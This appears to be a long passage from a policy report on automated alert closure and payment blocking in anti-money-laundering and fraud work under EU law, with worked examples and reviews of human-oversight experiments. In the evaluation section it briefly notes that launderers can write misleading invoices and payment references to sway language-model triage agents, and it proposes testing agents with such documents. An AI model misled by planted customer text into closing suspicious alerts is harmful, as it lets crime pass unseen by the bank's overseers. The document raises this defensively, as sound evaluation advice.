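A clean sample of 500 is also weak evidence that there are few errors. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it is consistent with about 90 hidden cases, or a tenth of all true alerts. This calculation holds only if the checker recognises every true case. The Dutch Banking Association warns that staff often review sampled cases in a shortened process, without contacting the customer. If staff recognise only half of the true cases, the chance that 500 checks reveal nothing rises to about 74 per cent.

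A bank can improve its chance of finding a hidden case by sampling closures that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 12 of the 18 hidden cases are among the 1,500 closures in that group. A random sample of 500 of those closures would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one hidden case. But it would miss the other six cases, which scored very low, and the bank could not use it to estimate the error rate for all closures.

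Testing the model on cases already known to be suspicious is more efficient. If the bank tests it on 500 confirmed cases that were not used in its training, a model that closes 2 per cent of true alerts will wrongly close about ten. The chance that it closes none is less than 1 in 10,000. However, this method covers only crimes that analysts recognised in the past.

The bank can also run the model for a month without letting it close anything. The model records what it would have closed, and analysts review every alert without seeing its recommendation. This reveals every wrong closure that the analysts can recognise, but delays the savings by a month. The Dutch Banking Association argues that such a parallel run should not be required by default when a bank replaces its rules with a model. However, a month's delay seems modest when the model will dismiss three quarters of the bank's false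 alerts without anyone seeing them.

### What false-positive figures measure

The term "false-positive rate" can mean either the share of innocent transactions that are flagged or the share of alerts that are wrong. In the example, the first is 2 per cent and the second is 95.7 per cent. The estimate that more than 98 per cent of alerts in rule-based systems are false positives refers to the share of alerts that are wrong, which depends heavily on how common crime is among the bank's customers. If only 100 of the million transactions were suspicious, 99.6 per cent of the same monitor's alerts would be wrong, although it would be no worse at telling suspicious transactions from innocent ones. Comparing two banks by this figure alone is therefore misleading.

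Banks can measure the share of false alerts directly, because analysts record the outcome of each alert, but they can only estimate how many true cases they miss. The Dutch Banking Association mentions catching 95 per cent of relevant cases as a possible target for a model.

The pilot at United Overseas Bank found more true positives and fewer false ones. Closing alerts cannot add true positives, so the pilot must have tested more than automatic closure. Its result is also a reason for some caution about the example's invented figure of 75 per cent. With the pilot's 40 per cent reduction, analysts in the example would have 11,988 false alerts left to review, more than twice as many as with a 75 per cent reduction.

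Accuracy is an especially poor measure for language-model agents and other systems that close alerts. An agent that closed every alert in the example without reading it would be right 95.7 per cent of the time. A useful evaluation has to include enough true alerts and report separately how many of them the agent closed. A test on 300 ordinary alerts would contain about 13 true ones. Even if the agent closed none of the 13, its real error rate on true alerts could be as high as 20 per cent.

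An evaluation of an agent should also include misleading documents. A triage model mostly uses figures such as weekly cash deposits, but an agent may read invoices and payment references that the customer wrote, and a launderer can make these sound innocent. The evaluators should also run each case several times, because an agent may reach different conclusions about the same file.

Any such test is only as reliable as the outcomes it treats as correct. Banks label past alerts in various ways, such as by whether an analyst escalated the case, whether the bank reported it, or whether it later dropped the customer. The Dutch Banking Association accepts that none of these labels is a gold standard. Dutch banks currently report unusual activity and will switch to reporting suspicious activity in July 2027. The association considers its methods suitable for both, but a model trained to predict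 reports of unusual activity may not predict reports of suspicious activity as well, so a bank would be wise to test it again after the change.

### AMLA's rule on automatic closure

AMLA published draft monitoring guidelines on 3 June 2026. Abbott Pugh (2026) reports in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* that the final version appeared on 2 December. The rules described here come from the June draft. AMLA may have changed their wording, so firms should check the final text before they let software close alerts.

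The law firm CMS (2026) reports in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* that AMLA's draft guidelines allow automatic closure only where the automated analysis finds no indication of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material sign of money laundering or terrorist financing. Firms must assess all alerts without undue delay and give priority to those with the highest risk.

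It is debatable whether a low score is enough to close an alert. Suppose Marta Kovač, now an investor in the fund, sells her dental practice and pays €300,000 of the proceeds into it. A triage model might close the resulting alert because most similar payments in the past were innocent, but the payment is still unusual for her and the model's analysis doesn't explain it. An agent could explain it by finding the contract of sale and confirming that the amount and date are consistent with the payment. Read strictly, the draft would allow the alert to be closed on the basis of the agent's findings but not the model's score.

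Banks will prefer a more lenient reading, in which a low score counts as a finding that nothing looks suspicious. The strict reading would make many triage models hard to justify, because they close alerts on the basis of such scores. But the strict reading fits the wording better, and it fits the AMLR's duty to assess a doubtful transaction against all the relevant facts the firm knows. A cautious bank could let the model rank all alerts but close only those for which the file contains an innocent explanation.

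On either reading, some alerts should go to a person whatever their score, including alerts about customers the firm has rated high-risk or already reported, and alerts from unresolved news matches. If the report about Marta Kovács turns up again during monitoring, software may close the alert because the two women differ in age and occupation, but not merely because most matches on that name are wrong.

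The draft also requires monitoring to be explainable, regularly tested and documented. Firms that materially change their monitoring methods must follow a documented process for switching to the new method and validating it. AMLA expects effective human oversight of advanced tools where appropriate, which is a weaker standard than requiring a person to approve each closure.

Explaining a closure means showing why the software rated the alert as low risk. The Dutch Banking Association suggests including signs of low risk in the model, such as a long and stable payment history, so that analysts can see what lowered the score. This helps analysts, but it may also help a launderer who first builds up such a history.

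A firm remains responsible for a model it buys from a vendor. PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026) explains that firms should not adopt a vendor's default settings without validating them, or base material decisions on a tool they do not sufficiently understand. Kovač's fund manager would therefore need to know the score at which the vendor's tool closes an alert, and have evidence that this threshold suits its own investors.

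A bank could try to avoid the closure rule by merging its two models into one that raises only 5,877 alerts. The software would then close no alerts, but the bank would still miss the same 18 suspicious transactions and would have no record of them as alerts. The draft's general duties to test and explain the system would still apply. Supervisors should therefore ask which transactions fall below the threshold in both designs.

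### Objections from industry and civil society

The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), on behalf of e-money issuers and payment firms, supports the use of AI where it improves monitoring but asks AMLA to state that it is not compulsory. It argues that firms should have to consider whether advanced tools suit them but be free to conclude that they do not. CMS describes the draft in much the same way, as requiring firms to assess such tools. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, reads one passage on updating customer information as requiring firms to use automated systems unless this is impossible. Organisations as different as the EMA and Privacy First both found the point unclear, which suggests that the wording needed work.

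The Electronic Money Association also finds the draft's provisions on data testing too vague about scope, method and frequency. In the sampling example, a bank that checks 500 closures a month and one that checks 2,300 could both claim to test regularly. The association complains too that the draft does not define "materially". Without a definition, it is unclear whether losing 18 of 900 true alerts is material.

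The association's third concern is commercial software with secret inner workings. The draft requires a firm to have enough information to oversee, challenge and explain a model, but not to understand it in full technical detail. The association wants the required information to exclude source code, model parameters and training data. That seems acceptable for automatic closure if the vendor lets the firm run its own confirmed cases through the tool, because the firm would learn more about missed crime from those tests than from the source code.

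Small firms have too few cases. Accountancy Europe's *AMLA consultation on ongoing monitoring* (2026) asks for more proportionate rules for smaller accountancy practices and other businesses outside finance. AMLA (2026) designed the guidelines for obliged entities of every size, and PayTechLaw notes that AMLA does not regard proportionality as a lower standard.

Suppose Kovač's fund manager receives 400 alerts a year, of which 4.3 per cent, or about 17, are true. A tool that wrongly closes 2 per cent of true alerts would make one such error roughly every three years. The manager could not measure that error rate from its own records and would depend on the vendor's evidence from other firms, whose customers may be quite different. Automatic closure is therefore almost impossible for a firm of this size to validate. It also saves little time, since reviewing all 400 alerts by hand takes about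 67 hours a year at ten minutes each.

Privacy First wants AMLA to prohibit automated systems for detecting crime, because it considers their effectiveness unproven and their discriminatory effects well documented. It cites a March 2026 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit on banks' anti-money-laundering work, which according to Privacy First shows that there is no evidence the work is effective. It also criticises the draft for never mentioning that human intervention must be meaningful.

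This criticism exposes a weakness in the case for triage. The example assumes that 1,000 transactions are suspicious, but no bank knows its true number, so no bank can be sure what share of the crime it finds. A ban is harder to defend, because it would include models that only close alerts. Without those models, the bank in the example would have to investigate another 14,985 innocent transactions each month, and some of the customers involved would have to explain themselves to the bank for no reason.

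### Who bears the cost of each error

When software wrongly closes an alert, a launderer keeps an account and moves the proceeds of a crime onward. The victims don't know that the bank had a warning, so nobody complains. If the software wrongly leaves an alert open, a customer like Kovač may face questions about her income or wait weeks for her money. She notices the delay but may never learn its cause.

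The bank's threshold sets the trade-off between these two harms. In the example, the software closes about 830 innocent alerts for each suspicious transaction it misses. Most of those alerts would not have affected the customer, because an analyst would have closed them within minutes. If one in 20 would have led to a request for documents, the software spares about 42 customers such a request for each suspicious transaction it misses. Whether this is acceptable depends on the crime, since sparing 42 customers a request is a stronger reason to risk missing a small tax offence than to risk missing human trafficking. Senior management should make this choice knowingly and not leave it to whoever configures the software.

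Firms have financial reasons both to close alerts automatically and to escalate them, and neither has much to do with the customer's interests. Every alert an analyst reviews costs money, which favours raising the threshold below which software closes alerts. Fear of penalties favours escalation. Privacy First quotes a 2023 warning by a Council of Europe committee that firms afraid of fines may share more personal data "just in case".

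Unnoticed wrong closures also affect the next version of the model. If the bank retrains it only on alerts that analysts reviewed, the 18 hidden cases are missing from the data. If the bank counts all closed alerts as innocent, the model learns its own mistakes as correct answers. The bank can reduce both problems by sending analysts a random share of the alerts that the model would close and using their findings for training.

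A model may also leave false alerts open more often for some groups of customers than for others. Suppose 15,000 of the false alerts concern customers who bank only at home and 4,980 concern customers who send money to family abroad. If the model closes 80 per cent of the first group's alerts and 60 per cent of the second's, it closes 75 per cent overall, but a false alert in the second group is twice as likely to stay open. A bank that tests only for missed crime would not discover this difference. The Dutch Banking Association recommends comparing false-positive rates between groups and warns that models trained on biased decisions can reinforce the bias.

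## Blocking payments and accounts before a person has looked

Customers don't notice when software wrongly closes an alert, but they notice at once when it wrongly blocks a payment or locks an account, possibly before any employee has looked at the case. EU law accepts some automatic blocks, mainly where the money would be gone before a person could review the payment.

### Where there is no time for a person

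A card terminal waits only a few seconds for the bank's response. A thief who has taken over an account can change the phone number, add a new payee and empty the account within minutes, often at night. The bank must also stop a payment that matches a sanctions list before it goes through, because the payment itself would break the law.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 instant transfers a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software stops 80 of the fraudulent transfers and 0.05 per cent of the genuine ones, which is about 500. These figures are invented. The bank needs software because its staff could not check a million transfers a day in advance. It also needs people, because 86 per cent of the 580 stopped payments are genuine and someone has to release them.

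### Ten seconds for an instant transfer

The Instant Payments Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/886, requires an instant transfer in euros to reach the payee within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Euro-area banks have had to accept incoming instant transfers since January 2025 and let customers send them since October 2025.

Ten seconds is too short to investigate a sanctions match. Banks used to compare the names on each transfer with the sanctions lists, and often rejected a payment only because a name looked similar. The regulation instead requires each provider of instant euro transfers to compare its own customers with the EU's lists of people whose assets are frozen, immediately after a new listing takes effect and at least once every calendar day. While an instant transfer is under way, neither bank may repeat that check on the payer or the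 payee. The rule does not affect other kinds of sanctions or money-laundering checks.

This helps people who share a name with someone newly listed. If Marta Kovač is one of them, her bank finds the match once, an analyst compares the dates of birth, and the bank records that she is a different person. Under the old method, every transfer she made might have failed. However, the match now applies to her whole account. If the software locks the account and nobody reviews the match until Monday, she can't use the money in it over the weekend.

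Sanctions law requires a bank to freeze a listed person's assets, so it can authorise an automatic freeze. It is less clear whether the law also authorises freezing the account of someone who merely has a similar name. EU sanctions regulations generally protect a firm that freezes money in good faith, unless it was negligent. A bank could rely on that protection for a few hours while it checks whether the customer is the listed person, but it would have much more difficulty if it left the account frozen for a month without comparing their dates of birth.

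### What the Payment Services Regulation will require

A new Payment Services Regulation is set to change the rules on suspicious payments, but it is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament's economic affairs committee has also approved the text, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December (The Paypers, 2026, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*). If the regulation appears in the Official Journal between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main fraud rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

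The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 April, contains the agreed wording. Some articles have different numbers in the October version. The text requires the payer's bank to monitor each payment before executing it, and the payee's bank to do so before releasing the money. A bank that does not monitor a payment is liable if the payer loses money, and it has the burden of proving that it complied.

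A bank must normally execute an authorised payment that meets the terms of its contract with the payer. But if the bank has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, it must suspend the payment. It may not rely solely on a mismatch between the payee's name and account number, and an unusual payment is not in itself a reason to suspect fraud. After suspending an ordinary transfer, the bank must tell the payer what information it needs or what she should do, and give her enough information to understand the risk. It must make all reasonable efforts to reach her before the end of the next business day, the normal deadline for the transfer, and then decide whether to execute it.

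The bank uses its monitoring and any other information it has to decide whether to refuse an instant transfer, and it does not have to contact the payer first. If it refuses, it must notify her within ten seconds of receiving the order, giving the specific reasons and, where applicable, a procedure for correcting the decision, unless other law prohibits this. It may not charge her for a refusal based on suspected fraud.

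No person can take part in a decision with that deadline, so the regulation accepts automatic refusals in practice. Its preamble confirms that a solely automated refusal or suspension is allowed only with suitable measures to protect the customer's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The article on refusals provides for reasons and a correction procedure, but does not expressly give the customer a right to human review. Since SCHUFA requires the authorising law to contain such a right, a bank should not assume that the regulation is enough to authorise these refusals under the GDPR. The contract exception is a good alternative for instant transfers, because the bank cannot complete a transfer within ten seconds if an employee has to approve it. That exception comes with a right to human intervention, so the correction procedure should let the customer reach a person.

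The new rules also give banks a stronger reason to block payments. A bank that has justified reasons to suspect fraud and lets the payment through must bear the loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently. But for the rules on late and missing payments, the text treats a refused order as never received, which appears to exclude liability under those rules for a mistaken refusal. A customer whose payment was wrongly blocked may still have a claim under national law, though few people would sue over a two-day delay. Banks must include refunds made and refused in their annual fraud statistics, but the text does not mention genuine payments that they stopped. Supervisors who want to know whether banks block too much will have to ask for those figures.

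The payee's bank may return money if it has justified reasons to suspect that the money came from fraud, and must return it if those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". According to the preamble, the higher standard is meant to prevent banks from excluding customers too readily. Banks will also have to share data about suspected fraudsters with each other. They may not close an account or turn away a prospective customer solely because of shared information that they have not assessed. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) also highlights this safeguard.

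A fraud suspicion can also trigger the AMLR, because fraud is one of the crimes that generate money to launder. According to the preamble, a bank that suspects a fraudulent payment must also hold it under the AMLR and report it. Before releasing a payment cleared under the fraud rules, an analyst should therefore check that no money-laundering suspicion remains. The ban on tipping off still applies when the bank contacts the payer.

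Some protections against account takeover apply to every customer by default. If a customer raises her spending limit remotely or activates the bank's mobile app on a phone, the change takes effect only after four hours. She can shorten the delay or opt out, but that change also takes effect only after the current delay has passed. The delay gives her time to react to a warning about a change she did not make. Because it involves no judgement about a particular customer, it is easier to justify than a block based on a score.

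Most of these rules will not protect Kovač as an investor. The regulation defines a payment account as one that can send money to third parties and receive it from them, which her holding in the fund cannot do. A brokerage account that pays out only to her own bank account probably falls outside the definition too, but one with a debit card may fall within it. The current payment services directive also excludes payments that funds and investment firms make when they redeem or sell securities. Often, therefore, no payment law will set a deadline for fund managers and brokers to review a block, and they must rely on the GDPR and the AMLR to work out how long they may wait.

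### The fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber, the online platform mentioned earlier, €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026, after 171 drivers complained. The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*). The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped.

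Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch data protection authority also found that the software had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked with it on the case and states in *Automated decisions* (2026) that there was no human intervention at all and that the decisions significantly affected drivers because they could no longer make trips and earn money.

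Uber replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies included human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many drivers lost income because of them. PPC Land (2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

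The human review Uber describes came before a driver was permanently removed, but the driver had already lost income by then, so it does not rebut the finding on temporary suspensions. The argument that suspensions were brief is more relevant because it concerns the seriousness of the effect, although a driver suspended for even a day does not recover that day's earnings. The authority evidently did not consider the argument sufficient for people who depended on the app for work.

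The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the deactivations, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." This is more convincing as a comment on Uber's situation than as a rule for every automatic block with a serious effect, which would prevent many of the blocks that protect people from thieves. A driver suspected of taking detours might overcharge a few more passengers while an employee reads the file, and Uber can refund them. If a bank waits while a thief transfers Kovač's savings, it may never recover the money. Firms that want to block first should therefore be able to explain what would be lost by waiting.

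PPC Land suggests that the analysis would have been different under the Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22. The rewrite's wider contract exception might have helped Uber argue that automation was permitted, but Uber would still have had to inform drivers properly and give them access to human review. The authority's announcement does not show how much of the fine was for the lack of human involvement and how much was for the other breach.

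### When a temporary block has a significant effect

The Uber decision suggests that whether a temporary block falls under Article 22 can depend on how long it lasts, what the person needs the account for, and whether lifting the block restores what they have lost. A two-day freeze on a brokerage account may cost a professional trader two days' income, while an investor who makes one purchase a year might not notice it.

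**A declined card payment.** If a shop declines Kovač's card for an €80 purchase and she pays with another, the effect is too small for Article 22. It could be serious if the card is her only means of paying for a hotel or medicine abroad, particularly if the bank blocks the card as well as the payment. The contract exception then fits well, because a card payment needs an answer within seconds. It justifies the initial refusal, but not leaving the card blocked after an employee could have spoken to her. Under the new payment rules, the bank must reassess the block within two business days, so a traveller whose only card is blocked on Friday evening can be without money until Tuesday.

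Many funds pay investors a few days after they ask to redeem their units. If the manager holds Kovač's €50,000 redemption for two days but still pays on the usual date, the hold has practically no effect. If the money arrives two days late, she will usually be annoyed but not seriously harmed. The harm could be serious if she needs the money on the usual date to finish buying a flat and could lose her deposit without it.

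Even a short hold can also cause a lasting loss if market prices fall. If a broker prevents a customer from selling shares worth €50,000 and they fall by 8 per cent in two days, she is €4,000 poorer when the broker lifts the hold. A broker concerned only about a withdrawal to an unfamiliar bank account should stop the withdrawal and let her sell the shares. If it suspects that a thief is giving the orders, it may have to stop the sale too, which makes prompt review more important.

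Where a redemption hold has a serious effect, the contract exception can cover its first few hours. The manager has contracted to pay Kovač, so stopping a payment to a thief is part of performing that contract. But a fund that normally takes three days to pay has time to have an employee review the hold, so it cannot claim that it needs to leave the decision to software alone for two days. The AMLR requires a firm to hold a transaction it suspects, but for the reasons given earlier, it is doubtful whether it contains enough safeguards to authorise a serious decision by software alone.

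A month-long freeze will usually be a significant effect, even for someone with other savings. It prevents the customer from using their own property, may cause them to miss payments, and can amount to a refusal to maintain the relationship, for which the AMLR requires human intervention. No firm needs a month of purely automated processing to perform a contract. Consent is also unsuitable, as it is for screening.

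That leaves authorisation by law. If Kovač were on a sanctions list, the law would require the freeze for as long as she remained on it. If a financial intelligence unit orders a bank to suspend an account, a public authority has made the decision and the bank is carrying it out. Neither case covers a freeze that continues only because an alert is still in a queue. As a block goes on, its effect grows and the firm can no longer argue that it had no time for human review. A block that was lawful when the software imposed it can therefore be unlawful ten days later, although no court has decided exactly when that change occurs.

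### Block briefly, then review promptly

An automatic block is much easier to defend if it is short, limited to what it needs to stop, reversible, and reviewed by a person before a fixed deadline. Several laws set time limits that can serve as a guide. The payment rules in the second and third rows will not apply until late 2028 at the earliest.

| What the firm blocks | Time limit | What must or may happen by then |
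|---|---|---|
| An instant transfer in euros | 10 seconds | The money arrives, or the payer's bank refuses the order |
| An ordinary transfer on suspicion of fraud | End of the next business day | The bank tries to reach the payer and decides whether to pay |
| A card or other payment instrument | Two business days | The bank reassesses whether the block is still justified |
| A transaction suspected under the AMLR | Three working days after the report | If the authorities have not objected, the firm may weigh the risk and go ahead |
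| A redemption or brokerage account outside the payment rules | No fixed limit | The firm should set its own deadline |

Suppose a thief logs in to Kovač's fund account at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, replaces her bank details and orders the fund to redeem everything. The software should block the new bank details and the redemption, but leave her units invested. It should send a notice to the phone number and email address she used before the login, with a number she can call. An analyst can then ring her on a number already in the file. If she did not give the order, the manager cancels it and restores her access. If she did, the analyst releases it. If the fund does not process redemptions until Monday, a review on Saturday or Sunday would not delay a genuine order. Waiting for a weekly review meeting on Thursday could delay it by several days and change the price she receives for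 her units.

Asking the customer to confirm the payment in an app can shorten the queue. In the earlier example, reviewing 580 blocked transfers at ten minutes each takes about 97 hours a day, or 12 full-time employees. If 400 innocent customers confirm within minutes, analysts have 180 cases left, which take 30 hours. But a thief who controls the phone will also confirm the payment, and so may a victim who is being coached by a fraudster. The bank should therefore not accept a confirmation from a newly registered phone, and should send payments that resemble known scams to an analyst even if the customer confirms them.

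The deadline matters to innocent customers at least as much as the error rate. If analysts release the 500 genuine payments after two hours, those customers wait a total of 1,000 hours. If analysts take two days, the total is 24,000 hours, although the software made the same number of mistakes. A firm that spends its whole budget on a better model and has nobody on duty at weekends may do more harm than a firm with an ordinary model and a staffed telephone line.

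The firm must also decide what happens if nobody meets the deadline. Releasing every payment automatically would help thieves who act when the queue is long, and under the AMLR the firm may not release a suspicious transaction before reporting it. Leaving every block in place would make the deadline meaningless. A sensible compromise is to send an overdue case to a named senior employee, keep holding only the suspicious payment, and restore the rest of the account unless there is evidence that a thief still has access. For someone whose only money is in the account, the deadline should keep running through weekends and holidays.

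Repeated short blocks need the same attention as one long freeze. Five two-day holds in a month keep Kovač from her money for ten days, even if each one meets its deadline. Once an analyst has confirmed that a new payee or device belongs to her, the software should record this and not block her again for the same reason. Crypto platforms need to take particular care because blockchain transfers are usually irreversible. Where no law requires them to pay within seconds, they can delay a suspicious withdrawal long enough for an employee to look at it.

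## Whether human review corrects the machine's errors

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing that the software is wrong and changing the result. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly in hiring, lending and online retail. Their experiments give little support to the idea that adding a reviewer is enough, though they also show that people do not simply accept the software's results.

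### Professionals overseeing a fair and a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran the largest of these experiments, recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

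Before that, 528 members of the public had acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent a job, and they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would be a good worker or borrower. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

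Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose did well. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference, because participants followed the two versions equally often. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation.

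The AI still changed who succeeded. Without it, participants favoured women over men. The fair version removed this preference, while the generic version, which strongly favoured men, led participants to discriminate against women and against Italians. The fair version did not remove bias about nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. This fits the low rate of agreement with the AI. Participants often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, but their overrides did not cancel out its discrimination. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

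In other experiments, people agreed more closely with the machine. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which participants picked three of five candidates for interview, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices came to resemble the bias in the advice.

In both experiments, participants chose between strangers on the basis of a few characteristics and had no information that could prove the AI wrong. An analyst investigating a name match can have such information, for example that the suspect in the newspaper is 58 and Marta Kovač is 34. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how people treat a vague risk score than to how they treat a match they can check.

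### Fraud analysts who saw the score

Two experiments tested real fraud review, although only three people took part. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to approve or decline past payments at an online retailer that the retailer's model was uncertain about. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's fraud score, and finally also an explanation listing the six factors that had moved the score most.

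In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) brought back the same analysts and gave them payments they had not seen before. The ranges in the table cover three methods of generating explanations.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: correct decisions | 2021: fraud caught | 2022: correct decisions | 2022: fraud caught |
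|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% |

In the first experiment, seeing the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and analysts who saw the score did barely better than that. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

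In the second experiment, the score improved the analysts' accuracy, reversing the main result of the first. About 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real queue, and the analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The score also cut the share of payments they passed on from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent. The unrealistic amount of fraud in the 2021 sample may have misled the analysts, who were used to a queue in which most payments are genuine.

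As with alerts, accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every payment unread would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured results in money. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value, and a wrongly declined payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The second figure combines a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale with a 10 per cent chance of losing future orders worth three times as much.

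On this measure, the analysts lost 9.5 per cent of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9 per cent with it, a difference too small to be statistically significant. If all payments had the same value, approving everything would have lost about 13 per cent. The analysts therefore did better than approving everything, even though they missed half the fraud.

Explanations did not improve decisions in the second experiment. They slowed the analysts down and made them more confident. With explanations, the analysts felt sure of 27 to 36 per cent of their decisions, compared with 24 per cent when they saw only the score. Explanations made from random or irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of a payment, led to much the same performance. The analysts recognised that these explanations gave poor information but did not pass more payments to a senior colleague. A bank that adds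 reasons to its alert screen should not assume that its reviewers will catch more errors.

Both experiments ran their stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession. The retailer later learned which payments had been fraudulent, but banks rarely get such feedback on suspected laundering, so the same test would be much harder to run on anti-money-laundering analysts.

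### Why reviewers accept a wrong result

Automation bias is the most familiar explanation for why reviewers miss a machine's errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes it as a tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. The paper notes that research on modern workplaces with AI remains limited. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured the bias in an experiment on tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its answer, tutors were also wrong 66 per cent of the time and members of the public 76 per cent. Participants who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

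Anchoring is a more specific effect, in which people base their judgement on the first number they see and adjust it too little. If the screen opens with "match: 92 per cent", Kovač's analyst may look for reasons the two women could be the same person, such as a second home in Hungary. An analyst who opens the application and the article first is more likely to notice the women's ages. The results of the two fraud experiments conflict on whether displaying a score does more harm than good, so anchoring is a risk to test for but not a reason to hide every score.

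Fatigue plausibly causes analysts to miss true cases, but the effect is poorly measured. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes analysts who must decide quickly on a high volume of alerts, most of them false. An analyst who has closed 49 alerts in a row may expect to close the fiftieth and read it less carefully. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems* (2025) includes decision fatigue in a conceptual framework for anti-money-laundering work, which cannot show how many true cases tired analysts miss.

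More accurate software may replace analysts' habit of dismissing alerts with a habit of confirming them. If nine alerts in ten are correct, analysts learn to expect guilt and may also confirm the tenth, which flags an innocent customer.

Refusing a customer can also be safer for the analyst's career. If an analyst clears a launderer, the supervisor will find their name on the file, whereas probably nobody will ask about an innocent investor they turned away. Suppose clearing a launderer would hurt the analyst 200 times as much as refusing an innocent customer. Refusal is then safer for the analyst whenever the chance of guilt is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5 per cent. If the firm reduced that ratio to 20, the threshold would rise to 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. An analyst who saw a 1 per cent chance that Kovač was the Hungarian director would refuse her under the first ratio and accept her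 under the second.

The Joint Research Centre found similar evidence in its follow-up interviews. Participants said they put their employer's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

### The experience of bank customers in the Netherlands

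The best field evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), the Algemene Rekenkamer (Court of Audit) report that Privacy First cites, examines the effects of banks' anti-money-laundering checks. The eight banks in the study had the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time employees doing this work in 2024, so a simple lack of staff did not cause the harm.

Experiences of checks differed widely between groups of customers. Of 149 owners of hospitality businesses, 70 per cent reported no checks at all, although the sector handles a lot of cash. Of 75 former politicians and senior judges, more than 90 per cent reported checks, which the law requires for such people. In interviews, mosques and churches with migrant congregations described more frequent and more intrusive checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did. Mosques had to explain their Ramadan collections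 repeatedly, and banks questioned their transfers even within the Netherlands.

The auditors then read reports that banks had sent to the Dutch financial intelligence unit in 2023. Of 217 reports about suspected money laundering, 61.8 per cent concerned someone with a foreign-sounding name, which is disproportionately high compared with the share of the Dutch population that has a migration background. The Algemene Rekenkamer calls this an indication of discrimination but not proof. Sanctions and lists of high-risk countries explain part of the difference, and some crimes, such as labour exploitation, may involve migrants more often. The auditors did not examine the banks, so they do not know what criteria the banks used.

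The report contains fictional examples modelled on real cases. In one, a customer who is asked about a €19,000 cash deposit explains that it was a wedding present from friends and family. The bank accepts that such gifts are customary in his culture, but still reports him because it cannot rule out money laundering. The lower Dutch reporting threshold of unusual activity may be part of the reason.

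Some evidence also suggests that work pressure affects the quality of reports. The auditors scored 647 reports from five larger banks on a scale from 1 to 6, and the banks' averages ranged from 2.7 to 4.9. At one large bank, quality fell considerably during a burst of reporting, mainly because the reports contained standard text without real explanation. Deadlines agreed with the supervisor may have caused such bursts.

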